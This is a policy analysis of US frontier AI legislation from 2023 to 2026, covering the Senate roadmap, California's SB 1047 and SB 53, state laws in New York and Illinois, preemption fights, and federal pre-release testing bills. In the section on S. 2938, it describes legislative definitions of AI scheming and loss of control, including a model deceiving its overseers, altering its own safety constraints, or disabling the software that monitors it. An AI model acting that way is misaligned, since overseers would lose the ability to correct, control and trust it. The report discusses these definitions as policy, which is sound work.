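Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, had meanwhile started a process outside the committees. He worked with two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, and another Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. They arranged three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, one of them classified, and then held nine "AI Insight Forums" in the autumn. More than 150 people took part, including technology executives, researchers, trade unionists and civil rights leaders. The senators moderated the forums, and the public could not attend.

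The four senators published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 in a 31-page roadmap. Their most exact recommendation was that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence. They took that figure from an earlier national commission and asked for emergency funding to reach it sooner. Senators had used spending bills to stop the supersonic airliner and the Pentagon's data-mining programme, but Schumer's group wanted to use them to speed up research. Part of the money would have gone to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing office that has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

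They were more tentative about regulation. The four, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, wanted existing consumer and civil rights laws to apply to AI and asked committees to look for gaps in them. Where necessary, committees could write "case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses", including testing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *All-In on AI* (2024) points out that the group did not ask for a comprehensive AI law, a new agency or a general licensing system. The roadmap endorsed some bills that other senators had already introduced, such as one to give more researchers access to computing power, but it was not itself a bill and left other legislation to the committees.

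The Senate's AI report disappointed many outsiders, who had hoped for more after a year's work. Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected reactions in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. Frazier (2024), in *The Road to Regulating AI*, notes that critics objected to the report's emphasis on innovation and its lack of detail. Some people did praise it, though, including IBM's chief executive. Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint about the biologists of the 1970s also applied here, because senators were discussing policy in private with the companies they might have to regulate.

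The senators had a reasonable defence. AI falls under many committees, so no single one could examine the whole subject. They also thought people from rival camps would challenge one another more candidly in private, and they published the attendees' names with links to their written statements. Many senators needed the education. At the May hearing John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might damage it by regulating it anyway. Schumer told the Senate that the alternative had been to watch from the sidelines, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Applauds the Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy in the U.S. Senate* praised the group for balancing AI's benefits and dangers.

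This is a good defence of the forums but a weaker one of the roadmap. After senators have spent a year learning about a subject, it is fair to ask what they want the law to say, and on frontier models the group mostly left that question to the committees.

### The extreme-risk proposal of April 2024

A month before the roadmap came out, four other senators sent Schumer's group a more definite proposal. They were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and independent Angus King of Maine. Their letter, which appears in the Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), dealt only with the danger that AI might help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

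Developers of the largest and most advanced models would have had to guard against those four risks. A federal agency or coordinating body would have overseen developers, from the hardware they used to the release of the model, and the government would have revised the requirements as it learned more. The senators said they intended the rules only for models that did not yet exist.

To support their case, the senators cited Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who had told a Senate committee that a small group with powerful enough AI could one day develop a new weapon in secret. They admitted that a determined person could already find much of the relevant information online, but worried that a single tool might gather it for people with no training. President Biden's executive order, which his successor later revoked, already required reports on the largest training runs, but the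 senators wanted Congress to create a permanent system.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed the proposal but thought it too narrow. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) argued that people with good intentions could also cause a catastrophe if they lost control of a capable system. Under the four senators' plan, a developer would have had to prevent terrorists from misusing its model, but not necessarily to show that it could control the model.

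AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the proposal as "enacted". This is misleading because the proposal was a letter with a two-page outline. Romney did introduce a bill on the subject, S. 5616, in December 2024, but it expired when the Congress ended a few weeks later.

### Why no frontier safety law followed

Perhaps senators didn't agree on what the danger was. At the May 2023 hearing, Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked about songwriters' rights, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota about false information on polling places, and Hawley about the manipulation of voters. Near the end, Marcus said they had hardly discussed long-term risk. Licensing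 frontier models would have done little for songwriters, so a senator concerned mainly with copyright had no strong reason to spend time on licensing.

But disagreement about the danger was probably not the only obstacle. Senators can support the same law for different reasons, as Graham and Welch did when they both asked for an agency. The April 2024 proposal was about weapons, which worry both parties, yet it still took eight months to become a bill.

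The delay fits the other explanation, that the Senate had set up a process for studying AI but not for deciding what to do about it. Schumer's group could not amend a bill or send one to the floor. As majority leader, Schumer largely controlled which bills the Senate took up, so other senators had good reason to wait for his conclusions. He did not publish them until May 2024, less than six months before an election. Even Romney and his colleagues described their letter as an attempt "to start a dialogue".

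Still, this process did not prevent senators from introducing bills. *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* (Lumiere, 2026) cites a Brennan Center count of more than 150 AI bills introduced in that Congress, none of which became law. A count of separate bills can miss provisions inside larger laws, but it shows that members were willing to write legislation while the forums were going on. Hawley and Blumenthal led their own subcommittee and did not need Schumer's permission to turn their framework into a bill.

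The forums probably delayed supporters of a law by most of a year, but they don't explain why the roadmap proposed no licensing and no new agency. Schumer's group wanted to record what both parties could accept, and it found agreement on $32 billion a year for innovation. The lack of a law is better explained by senators' disagreement over which danger to address first and whether regulators, courts or existing laws should deal with it. They disagreed less about whether AI was dangerous. The voting record can't confirm this explanation, because the Senate never voted on a frontier safety bill in those two years.

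## State legislatures, and the Senate vote that kept their powers

In February 2024, while Chuck Schumer's group was writing its roadmap in Washington, State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in California's legislature. Both chambers had passed it by the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but California, New York and Illinois have since enacted milder laws on frontier models. Since 2025, members of Congress have been arguing over whether to let states have such laws.

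### California's SB 1047

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. As computing became cheaper, more models above the compute threshold would have cost less than $100 million to train, so the bill would not have covered them. It also covered versions made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data), if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency was to update the compute thresholds by 2027 and every year after that, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models.

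Before training began, the developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model or its derivatives that the developer controlled. The developer also had to write down the conditions under which it would do so. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters had to be able to cut off their customers and had to check who those customers were. But the bill left the decision to the companies and gave no official the power to order a shutdown.

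The liability rule required a developer to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American negligence law, that its model would not cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it; or other harms of comparable gravity. Harm from information the model provided did not count if an ordinary person could find that information elsewhere.

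If a model posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm, the developer could not have released it or used it for anything except training, testing and legal compliance. The developer would have judged the risk first, by testing its own model, and the state's attorney general could then have challenged that judgement in court. A judge deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care could have considered how good its safety plan was, whether it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with competitors' plans.

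Under SB 1047, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a violation that caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. Since covered models cost more than $100 million to train, the maximum penalties would usually have been at least $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also try to halt a dangerous release, but only by asking a judge for an injunction, a court order that requires or forbids an action.

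Wiener had already weakened the bill to win votes. Earlier drafts, reproduced in CalMatters Digital Democracy's *SB 1047*, would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state government and required developers to certify their compliance to it under penalty of perjury. The final version replaced this with an ordinary statement to the attorney general.

Industry groups still opposed it. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that the rules would entrench the largest developers. Wiener answered that only a few companies trained models expensive enough to be covered, and that most start-ups would have no new duties. A coalition of trade associations, including the Association of National Advertisers, warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent AI regulations" and wanted California to follow federal guidance.

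Meta publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of its models for anyone to use. It told legislators that the bill would jeopardise open-source AI, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024). Meta had some reason to worry. The bill's shutdown duty excluded copies outside the developer's control, but its rule on unreasonable risk had no such exclusion, so a developer had to consider what strangers might do with weights it could not take back.

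### The veto

According to FastDemocracy's record of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the state Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May 2024. The Assembly passed an amended version 48–16 on 28 August, with 15 members not voting, and the Senate accepted the amendments 30–9 the next day. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

The legislature could have overridden him with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. Wiener's bill had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly. FastDemocracy lists no override vote, and the bill died.

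Newsom objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to a large system even for basic tasks, whether or not it was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. But he did not accept that states should leave the subject to Washington, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act.

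Wiener replied that Newsom was criticising the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that he would have welcomed these criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill. He argued that the veto left developers with no binding restrictions from any American policymaker, because the companies' voluntary commitments were unenforceable and Congress was paralysed.

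Newsom was right that compute is a rough measure of danger, but his alternative, regulating high-risk uses, would have missed much of what worried Wiener. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous even if no hospital or bank uses it. And the law Newsom signed a year later used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so he can hardly have thought such a threshold unacceptable in itself. The best defence of his position is that the two measures used it differently. Including the wrong model does little harm if the threshold only decides who must publish documents, but it does much more harm if the law can keep that model off the market.

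### What three states enacted

After the veto, Newsom sought advice from a group of experts that included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047, as Fortune (2024) reported. Their advice became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, that required much less of developers. The state Senate gave it final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. He called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

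New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version kept the central idea of SB 1047, a ban on deploying any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators had agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the maximum fines by 90%, and brought the act close to California's law.

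Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law mostly resembles California's and New York's, but it also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, a part of SB 1047 that those two states had left out. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* classes the bill as broadly bipartisan, whereas SB 53 had only Democratic sponsors.

| | SB 1047, California (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York (as amended) | SB 315, Illinois |
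|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training compute | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 | Frontier models; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required before training | Published "frontier AI framework" | Published framework | Published framework |
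| Ability to shut down | Required | No | No | No |
| Ban on unreasonably risky release | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent audit | Yearly | No | No | Yearly |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of compute cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
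| Start | Audits and main penalties from January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the penalties under the Illinois law, and Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives its reporting deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the later start for frameworks and audits.

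None of the three laws lets an official order a developer to stop training a model or hold back its release. They require large developers to explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, to publish a report when they release a new model, and to tell the state about serious incidents. They also protect employees who report dangers.

A developer must follow the framework it publishes. If a company has promised not to release a model with certain dangerous abilities and releases one anyway, California's attorney general can sue it. But the company writes its own promises and can change them if it publishes its reasons. The $1 million fine is also small for these companies. It is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest developer that has to publish a framework.

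The laws could still help a legislature that later wanted to order a pause. Senators at the 2023 hearings had to rely largely on what executives chose to tell them, while California and Illinois will collect incident reports and summaries of the risks from models that developers use only internally. SB 1047 would have let the state act on such information by going to court to block a release, but under the laws that replaced it, legislators would first have to pass another bill.

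### The vote of 1 July 2025

Congress first tried to block state AI laws before any of these three existed. In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, led by Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, added a ten-year bar on state AI rules to President Trump's budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, with some exceptions, such as general laws that treated AI like any other technology. The House passed the bill by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known about the AI provision and would have opposed the bill if she had.

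The ban on state AI laws included no federal safety rules to replace the states' own. Its supporters put it in the budget bill because senators cannot filibuster a reconciliation bill. But a ban on its own had too little to do with the budget to stay in such a bill.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote it as a condition on federal money. Under his first version, states could lose funds they expected from a $42 billion programme to extend broadband internet. After discussions with the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether provisions fit the budget rules, he applied the condition to a new $500 million fund for broadband and AI infrastructure, so that states wanting a share would have to suspend their AI laws. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording still put the larger programme at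 risk.

Cruz and his allies said that state legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills, and that a start-up could not afford to follow 50 sets of rules while competing with China. Cruz compared the bar to the 1998 federal moratorium on internet taxes, which he credited with helping the early internet grow. Several large technology companies and investors supported him.

Opposition came from both parties. Forty state attorneys general objected, and so did 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary. They said that states had passed laws against real harms, such as sexual deepfakes, and that Congress was proposing to remove these protections without replacing them. Many of them also disliked the federal government telling states what they could regulate. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought ten years was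 far too long for a technology changing so fast. He preferred a federal transparency standard.

The decisive senator was Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had asked about songwriters' rights at the hearing in May 2023. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that shortened the bar to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. But a state law was exempt only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics pointed out that companies could use this phrase to attack the laws that the compromise was supposed to exempt.

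Blackburn withdrew her support the next day. She said Congress should not block the states until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and online privacy, and she joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the bar altogether. Early on 1 July, during an all-night series of votes on amendments, the Senate struck the provision by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

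The result makes the Senate look more united than it was. Cruz and other supporters of preemption voted to remove his provision once they could see that it would lose. With Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Susan Collins and other Republicans opposed, Cruz probably had no majority, and his colleagues had little reason to cast an unpopular vote that wouldn't save the provision. The Senate rejected a long bar on state AI regulation with no federal standard to take its place. Many of the 99 would have accepted preemption on other terms, and Cruz kept trying to find terms that could pass.

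### Preemption from December 2025 to December 2026

In the autumn of 2025 House Republican leaders next looked for a way to put preemption into the annual defence bill, a must-pass measure, but gave up in early December for lack of support. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. He also threatened in the order to withhold some broadband money from states with those laws.

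But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said through his office the next day that "only Congress can establish a national framework that preempts state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The state laws remained law, although states now had to consider the cost of a federal lawsuit.

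The order also asked the president's advisers to recommend legislation, and the White House published a framework for Congress on 20 March 2026. The White House called for federal law to override state AI laws that imposed undue burdens. It argued that states should not regulate AI development at all, because development crosses state lines and affects national security. States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children, and their control over where companies could build data centres. The White House did not want a new federal regulator for AI, so if Congress had followed the framework, it would have stopped states from regulating developers on frontier safety without creating an agency to do so instead.

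In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered defenders of the states' powers a compromise. Their discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". In return, large frontier developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, much as they do under the California law. Federally licensed auditors would check them twice a year. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation, and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the federal rules.

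The draft would divide the states' powers at the moment of a model's release, preserving any state law on activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model, including its distribution and sale. A state legislature apparently could not pause training, but it might still be able to forbid companies from offering a dangerous model to its residents. Lawyers would argue about laws that apply both before and after release, such as a duty to publish a safety plan covering a model's whole life.

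The bar on state laws would take effect on enactment, but developers would have up to a year to publish their safety frameworks and hire auditors. Both the bar and the federal duties would expire three years after enactment. For up to a third of that period, a developer might have no binding state or federal duty to maintain a safety framework.

Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It also contains a form of emergency order. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. These three areas are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

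The bargaining changed after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. States could keep or pass stricter rules, making federal law a "floor" instead of a ceiling. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the revised bill would also require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable ones with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month. Lieu said he would reject any bill that treated federal standards as a ceiling, and began drafting his own bill with a federal floor. In the Senate, preemption was an obstacle in Cruz's talks with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

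As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals. The FRONTIER Act is a bill, the June text is a draft, and Trahan's floor is an outline without published legislative text.

### The cost of many rules, and of none

Law firms that advise technology companies describe differently how consistent the state laws are, which affects what it costs a developer to comply with several at once. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and thinks they amount to a de facto national standard. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reaches almost the same conclusion as Davis Wright Tremaine.

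The details support the second view. The laws differ mainly in how much they require, and they seldom conflict. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and one that hires an auditor to comply with Illinois law breaks no rule in New York. Developers still have to deal with three sets of officials and definitions, but most of these duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million, so the complaint that start-ups cannot afford lawyers has little to do with these laws. That complaint is much stronger against the hundreds of state bills on particular uses of AI, such as hiring or chatbots, which can affect small companies and may conflict with one another.

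A better argument for preemption is that one state can set policy for the whole country. Fewer than 4 per cent of Americans live in Illinois, yet its audit rule will in practice apply to models that everyone uses, because large developers are unlikely to build a separate model for one state. This would matter far more if a state ordered a pause. A national legislature is the better place for that decision, because the whole country would lose research and revenue, and might lose ground to foreign competitors, while only that state's voters could remove the legislators responsible. A state pause on training might also achieve little, since a developer could move the work to a data centre elsewhere.

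But Congress has not made it. The only American statutes written specifically to govern the safety of frontier models are state laws, and California enacted a replacement just a year after its governor vetoed an earlier bill. If Congress adopts a ceiling and later finds it too low, supporters of a stricter rule will have to overcome a filibuster to raise it, and in the meantime no state can act. The 41 senators who can now block a federal pause could then protect developers from the states as well. An expiry date, like the one in the June draft, limits this danger unless Congress renews the bar and lets the federal duties lapse.

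A floor avoids the problem but gives developers less of what they want, since any state could still add to it. That drawback is worth accepting on the evidence so far, because the three state laws add little cost for the companies they cover, and would add even less if states began to copy a federal standard. A ceiling would be easier to defend if the federal rules were at least as strict as those of Illinois and took effect on the day the state laws stopped. The June draft came close to meeting the first condition but did not meet the second. A floor would still need Republican votes, because Democrats will hold only 56 Senate seats in January, four short of the number needed for cloture.

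## The bill to test advanced AI before release

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 on 29 September 2025, the day Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53. Both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The senators had proposed licences for advanced models in 2023, but S. 2938 would instead require developers to submit their models to government testing before release. It sets no standard for passing, so a developer that cooperated with the testing could release its model whatever the results.

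### What developers would have to do

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would give the Energy Department 90 days after enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Every developer of a covered model would have to take part and, on request, give the department whatever the program needed. This could include the model's code, training data and weights, the software through which people use it, and details of its design and training.

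Nobody could deploy a covered model without meeting these duties. The bill defines "deploy" broadly to include selling the model, giving outsiders any access to it and publishing its weights. The fine for breaking the rules would be at least $1 million a day.

The department would test for what the bill calls "adverse AI incidents". These include loss of control, use of the model as a weapon by a hostile state or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming" (deceiving the people in charge of the system). Testers would have to attack a model's safeguards with at least the skill they expect from real attackers, and bring in independent assessors where feasible.

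The list also includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley named labour protections alongside national security, and his co-sponsor Blumenthal wanted a federal body to look out for threats to jobs. Testers can check in a laboratory whether a model gives instructions for a weapon, but not whether it will put clerks out of work, because that depends on what employers do with it.

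Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. Since the programme might not start until day 90, officials could have only nine months of results by then. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification and licensing, suggest whether a new agency was needed, and outline ways to monitor AI chips and cloud computing automatically. Officials would update it every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Hawley and Blumenthal had therefore postponed licensing until the government had evidence to base it on.

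The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the models covered, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Changing the definition would therefore be about as hard as passing a new law.

### A test that nobody can fail

The department would give each developer a report on the risks it found and could recommend ways to contain them. The developer wouldn't have to follow the advice, and could start selling a model right away even if testers found that it could help someone build a weapon.

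The bill's text contains no safety criteria that a model must meet and gives nobody the power to approve or reject a model, but some reporters described it as stricter. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a model would have to meet the bill's "required safety criteria", and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) referred to "testing and approval before deployment".

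Reason also quoted Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The tests don't give the government a veto, but the bill's information requests could act as one. The bill doesn't limit how many requests the department can make or how long it can take over them, and it doesn't define what taking part involves. An energy secretary who wanted to hold back a model could keep asking for more material, because the developer could not legally release the model until it had supplied it. The company would have to persuade a court that the programme didn't need the information. This gives officials a way to delay a model without explaining why it is dangerous, which is worse for both sides than an open power to refuse.

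The sponsors left out a pass mark because one of the bill's stated purposes is to base regulation on "empirical testing", and Congress can hardly set a standard before it has seen the results. But officials might learn of a serious danger and have no power under the bill to act on it. They would have to rely on other powers, as the Trump administration did in June 2026 when it used export controls against two Anthropic models. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026), senators asked the administration what process and standards it used to decide that a model was dangerous enough to restrict. Without a clear answer, a developer handing over its model under S. 2938 could not know what the government might do with the test results.

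The public might learn even less, because the testing would be classified and the bill doesn't require the department to publish any results. Blumenthal, however, said the programme would give people the information they needed to benefit from AI safely.

### Superintelligence, nationalisation and loss of control

The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all three of the following characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

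- It can operate on its own, effectively and for long stretches, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that might plausibly get around human control.

The bill's definition of superintelligence sets a lower bar than the word suggests. A system that merely matched people at most tasks would satisfy the part about human performance, whereas superintelligence usually means something well beyond human ability. The part about self-modification depends on what a system could "potentially" do and what might "plausibly" follow, so experts could disagree about the same model. Such wording would cause prolonged litigation in a ban, but it matters less here because the bill prohibits nothing on the basis of this definition. The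 definition only identifies what the department should look for and prepare for.

Part of that preparation is unusual for an American regulatory bill. The programme would have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The department could only propose nationalisation, and Congress would have to pass another law before the government took over a company. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) wrongly claimed that the department could then nationalise the technology itself. Still, investors might be nervous about putting money into a company that officials were planning how to seize, even if the plan was never used. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's article *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomed the wording as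 a sign that the senators took superintelligence seriously.

The definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" is broader still. Any one of seven kinds of behaviour is enough to meet it. In the first six, an AI system acts contrary to its instructions or programming, breaks its operators' rules, changes its own safety constraints without permission, goes beyond its intended scope, pursues goals other than the intended ones, or undermines the means of overseeing it or shutting it down. The seventh is other unpredictable behaviour that is harmful to humanity, and it is the only one that refers to harm.

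Read literally, the bill's definition of "loss of control" covers both a chatbot that gives a 60-word answer when asked for 50 words and a model that disables the software monitoring it. A count of such incidents would mean very little unless the department sorted them by severity, which the bill doesn't tell it to do. Collecting both kinds could still be useful, since small acts of disobedience may be early signs of worse ones. But Congress would need a much narrower definition before letting officials punish a developer or shut down a system for loss of control.

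### What an early release would cost

Suppose a developer releases a covered model on 1 March but doesn't join the programme and hand over the material the department has requested until 31 March. It has broken the law for 30 days, so at $1 million a day the minimum fine is $30 million. A court could impose more, because the bill sets no maximum.

How much that would deter a company depends on its size. A developer with revenue of $500 million a year, the level at which most duties under California's law begin, takes in about $41 million in 30 days, and the minimum fine would cost it nearly three-quarters of that. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $4.1 billion in 30 days, so it would lose only 0.7 per cent. It might pay the fine if it expected to win customers by releasing its model a month before a competitor.

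The fine therefore falls most heavily on smaller developers, which the sponsors probably didn't intend. Congress could tie the fine to revenue, or to the cost of the training compute, as in California's vetoed SB 1047. S. 2938 also has no procedure for withdrawing an illegally released model, and Congress could add one.

### Senator Warner's bill and its rivals

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced S. 5061 on 21 July 2026. In remarks prepared for the Senate floor, reproduced in Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026), he argued that the country's worst national security failures often come when officials recognise a threat but don't act until a crisis. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) explains that he was concerned about models that can find and exploit severe software flaws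 on their own. His bill therefore gives the main job to the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence and computer security.

Under the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a company would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The bill covers any model that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. It sets no compute threshold. A new board of officials and outside experts would develop the tests for deciding which abilities count.

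This addresses Newsom's complaint that a small model can be as dangerous as a large one. But a company may not know whether the law covers its model until it has built and tested it. The company would also have to wait for the board to design the tests, and the bill sets no deadline for that.

The bill would require companies to give the government access to their AI for testing, although Warner's office describes this as mandatory testing. Companies would not need government approval to release their AI, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding. The NSA would only offer guidance, and companies would not have to follow it or fix any problems the NSA found. The bill also doesn't specify what happens if the tests take longer than 21 days.

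The fine would be at least $100,000 a day, a tenth of the minimum in S. 2938. At that rate, a company that released its model 30 days too early would owe at least $3 million. But the attorney general would first have to notify the company and give it seven days to comply, so it might avoid the fine. To comply, the company would have to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. Withdrawal could cost a large developer much more than the fine, so requiring it may be the bill's best deterrent.

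The drafting is also flawed. The fine is for failing to provide access, but it accrues for each day the model is available without the NSA's guidance. A company that gave access late could therefore keep incurring fines while it waited for that guidance.

President Trump had already chosen a voluntary system. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) reported that he signed an executive order in June 2026 inviting developers to submit models up to 30 days before wider release and directing the NSA to develop classified tests of the models' cyber abilities. On 10 November, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House. Under the bill, release would generally depend on following the NSA's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory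 AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

| | S. 2938 (Hawley and Blumenthal) | S. 5061 (Warner) | American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | Executive order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill | Bill | Bill | In force |
| Taking part | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Main tester | Energy Department | NSA | NSA | NSA for cyber tests |
| Time for review | No limit | Access at least 21 days before release | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Up to 30 days |
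| Release after a bad result | Allowed | Allowed | Generally only after following the NSA's recommendations | Allowed |

Only the House bill would make release depend on a test result. It would also let a company release its model if officials missed their deadline, which protects developers from government delays. Congress could add both features to S. 2938, although objections on the Senate floor blocked a separate bill with a 45-day access period that autumn.

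### Secrets, testers and the risks before release

A model's weights are the developer's most valuable secret, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its owner's controls. A department that held copies of the weights of every leading American model would be an obvious target for foreign spies. S. 2938 contains no rules on how the department should store the weights, who may see them or when it must delete them. Supporters can reply that the Energy Department already guards nuclear weapons secrets and that the companies are targets too, but a second copy still gives thieves another place to steal the weights from. Testers could do much of their work on the developer's own machines, and the law should let the department take a copy only when that isn't possible.

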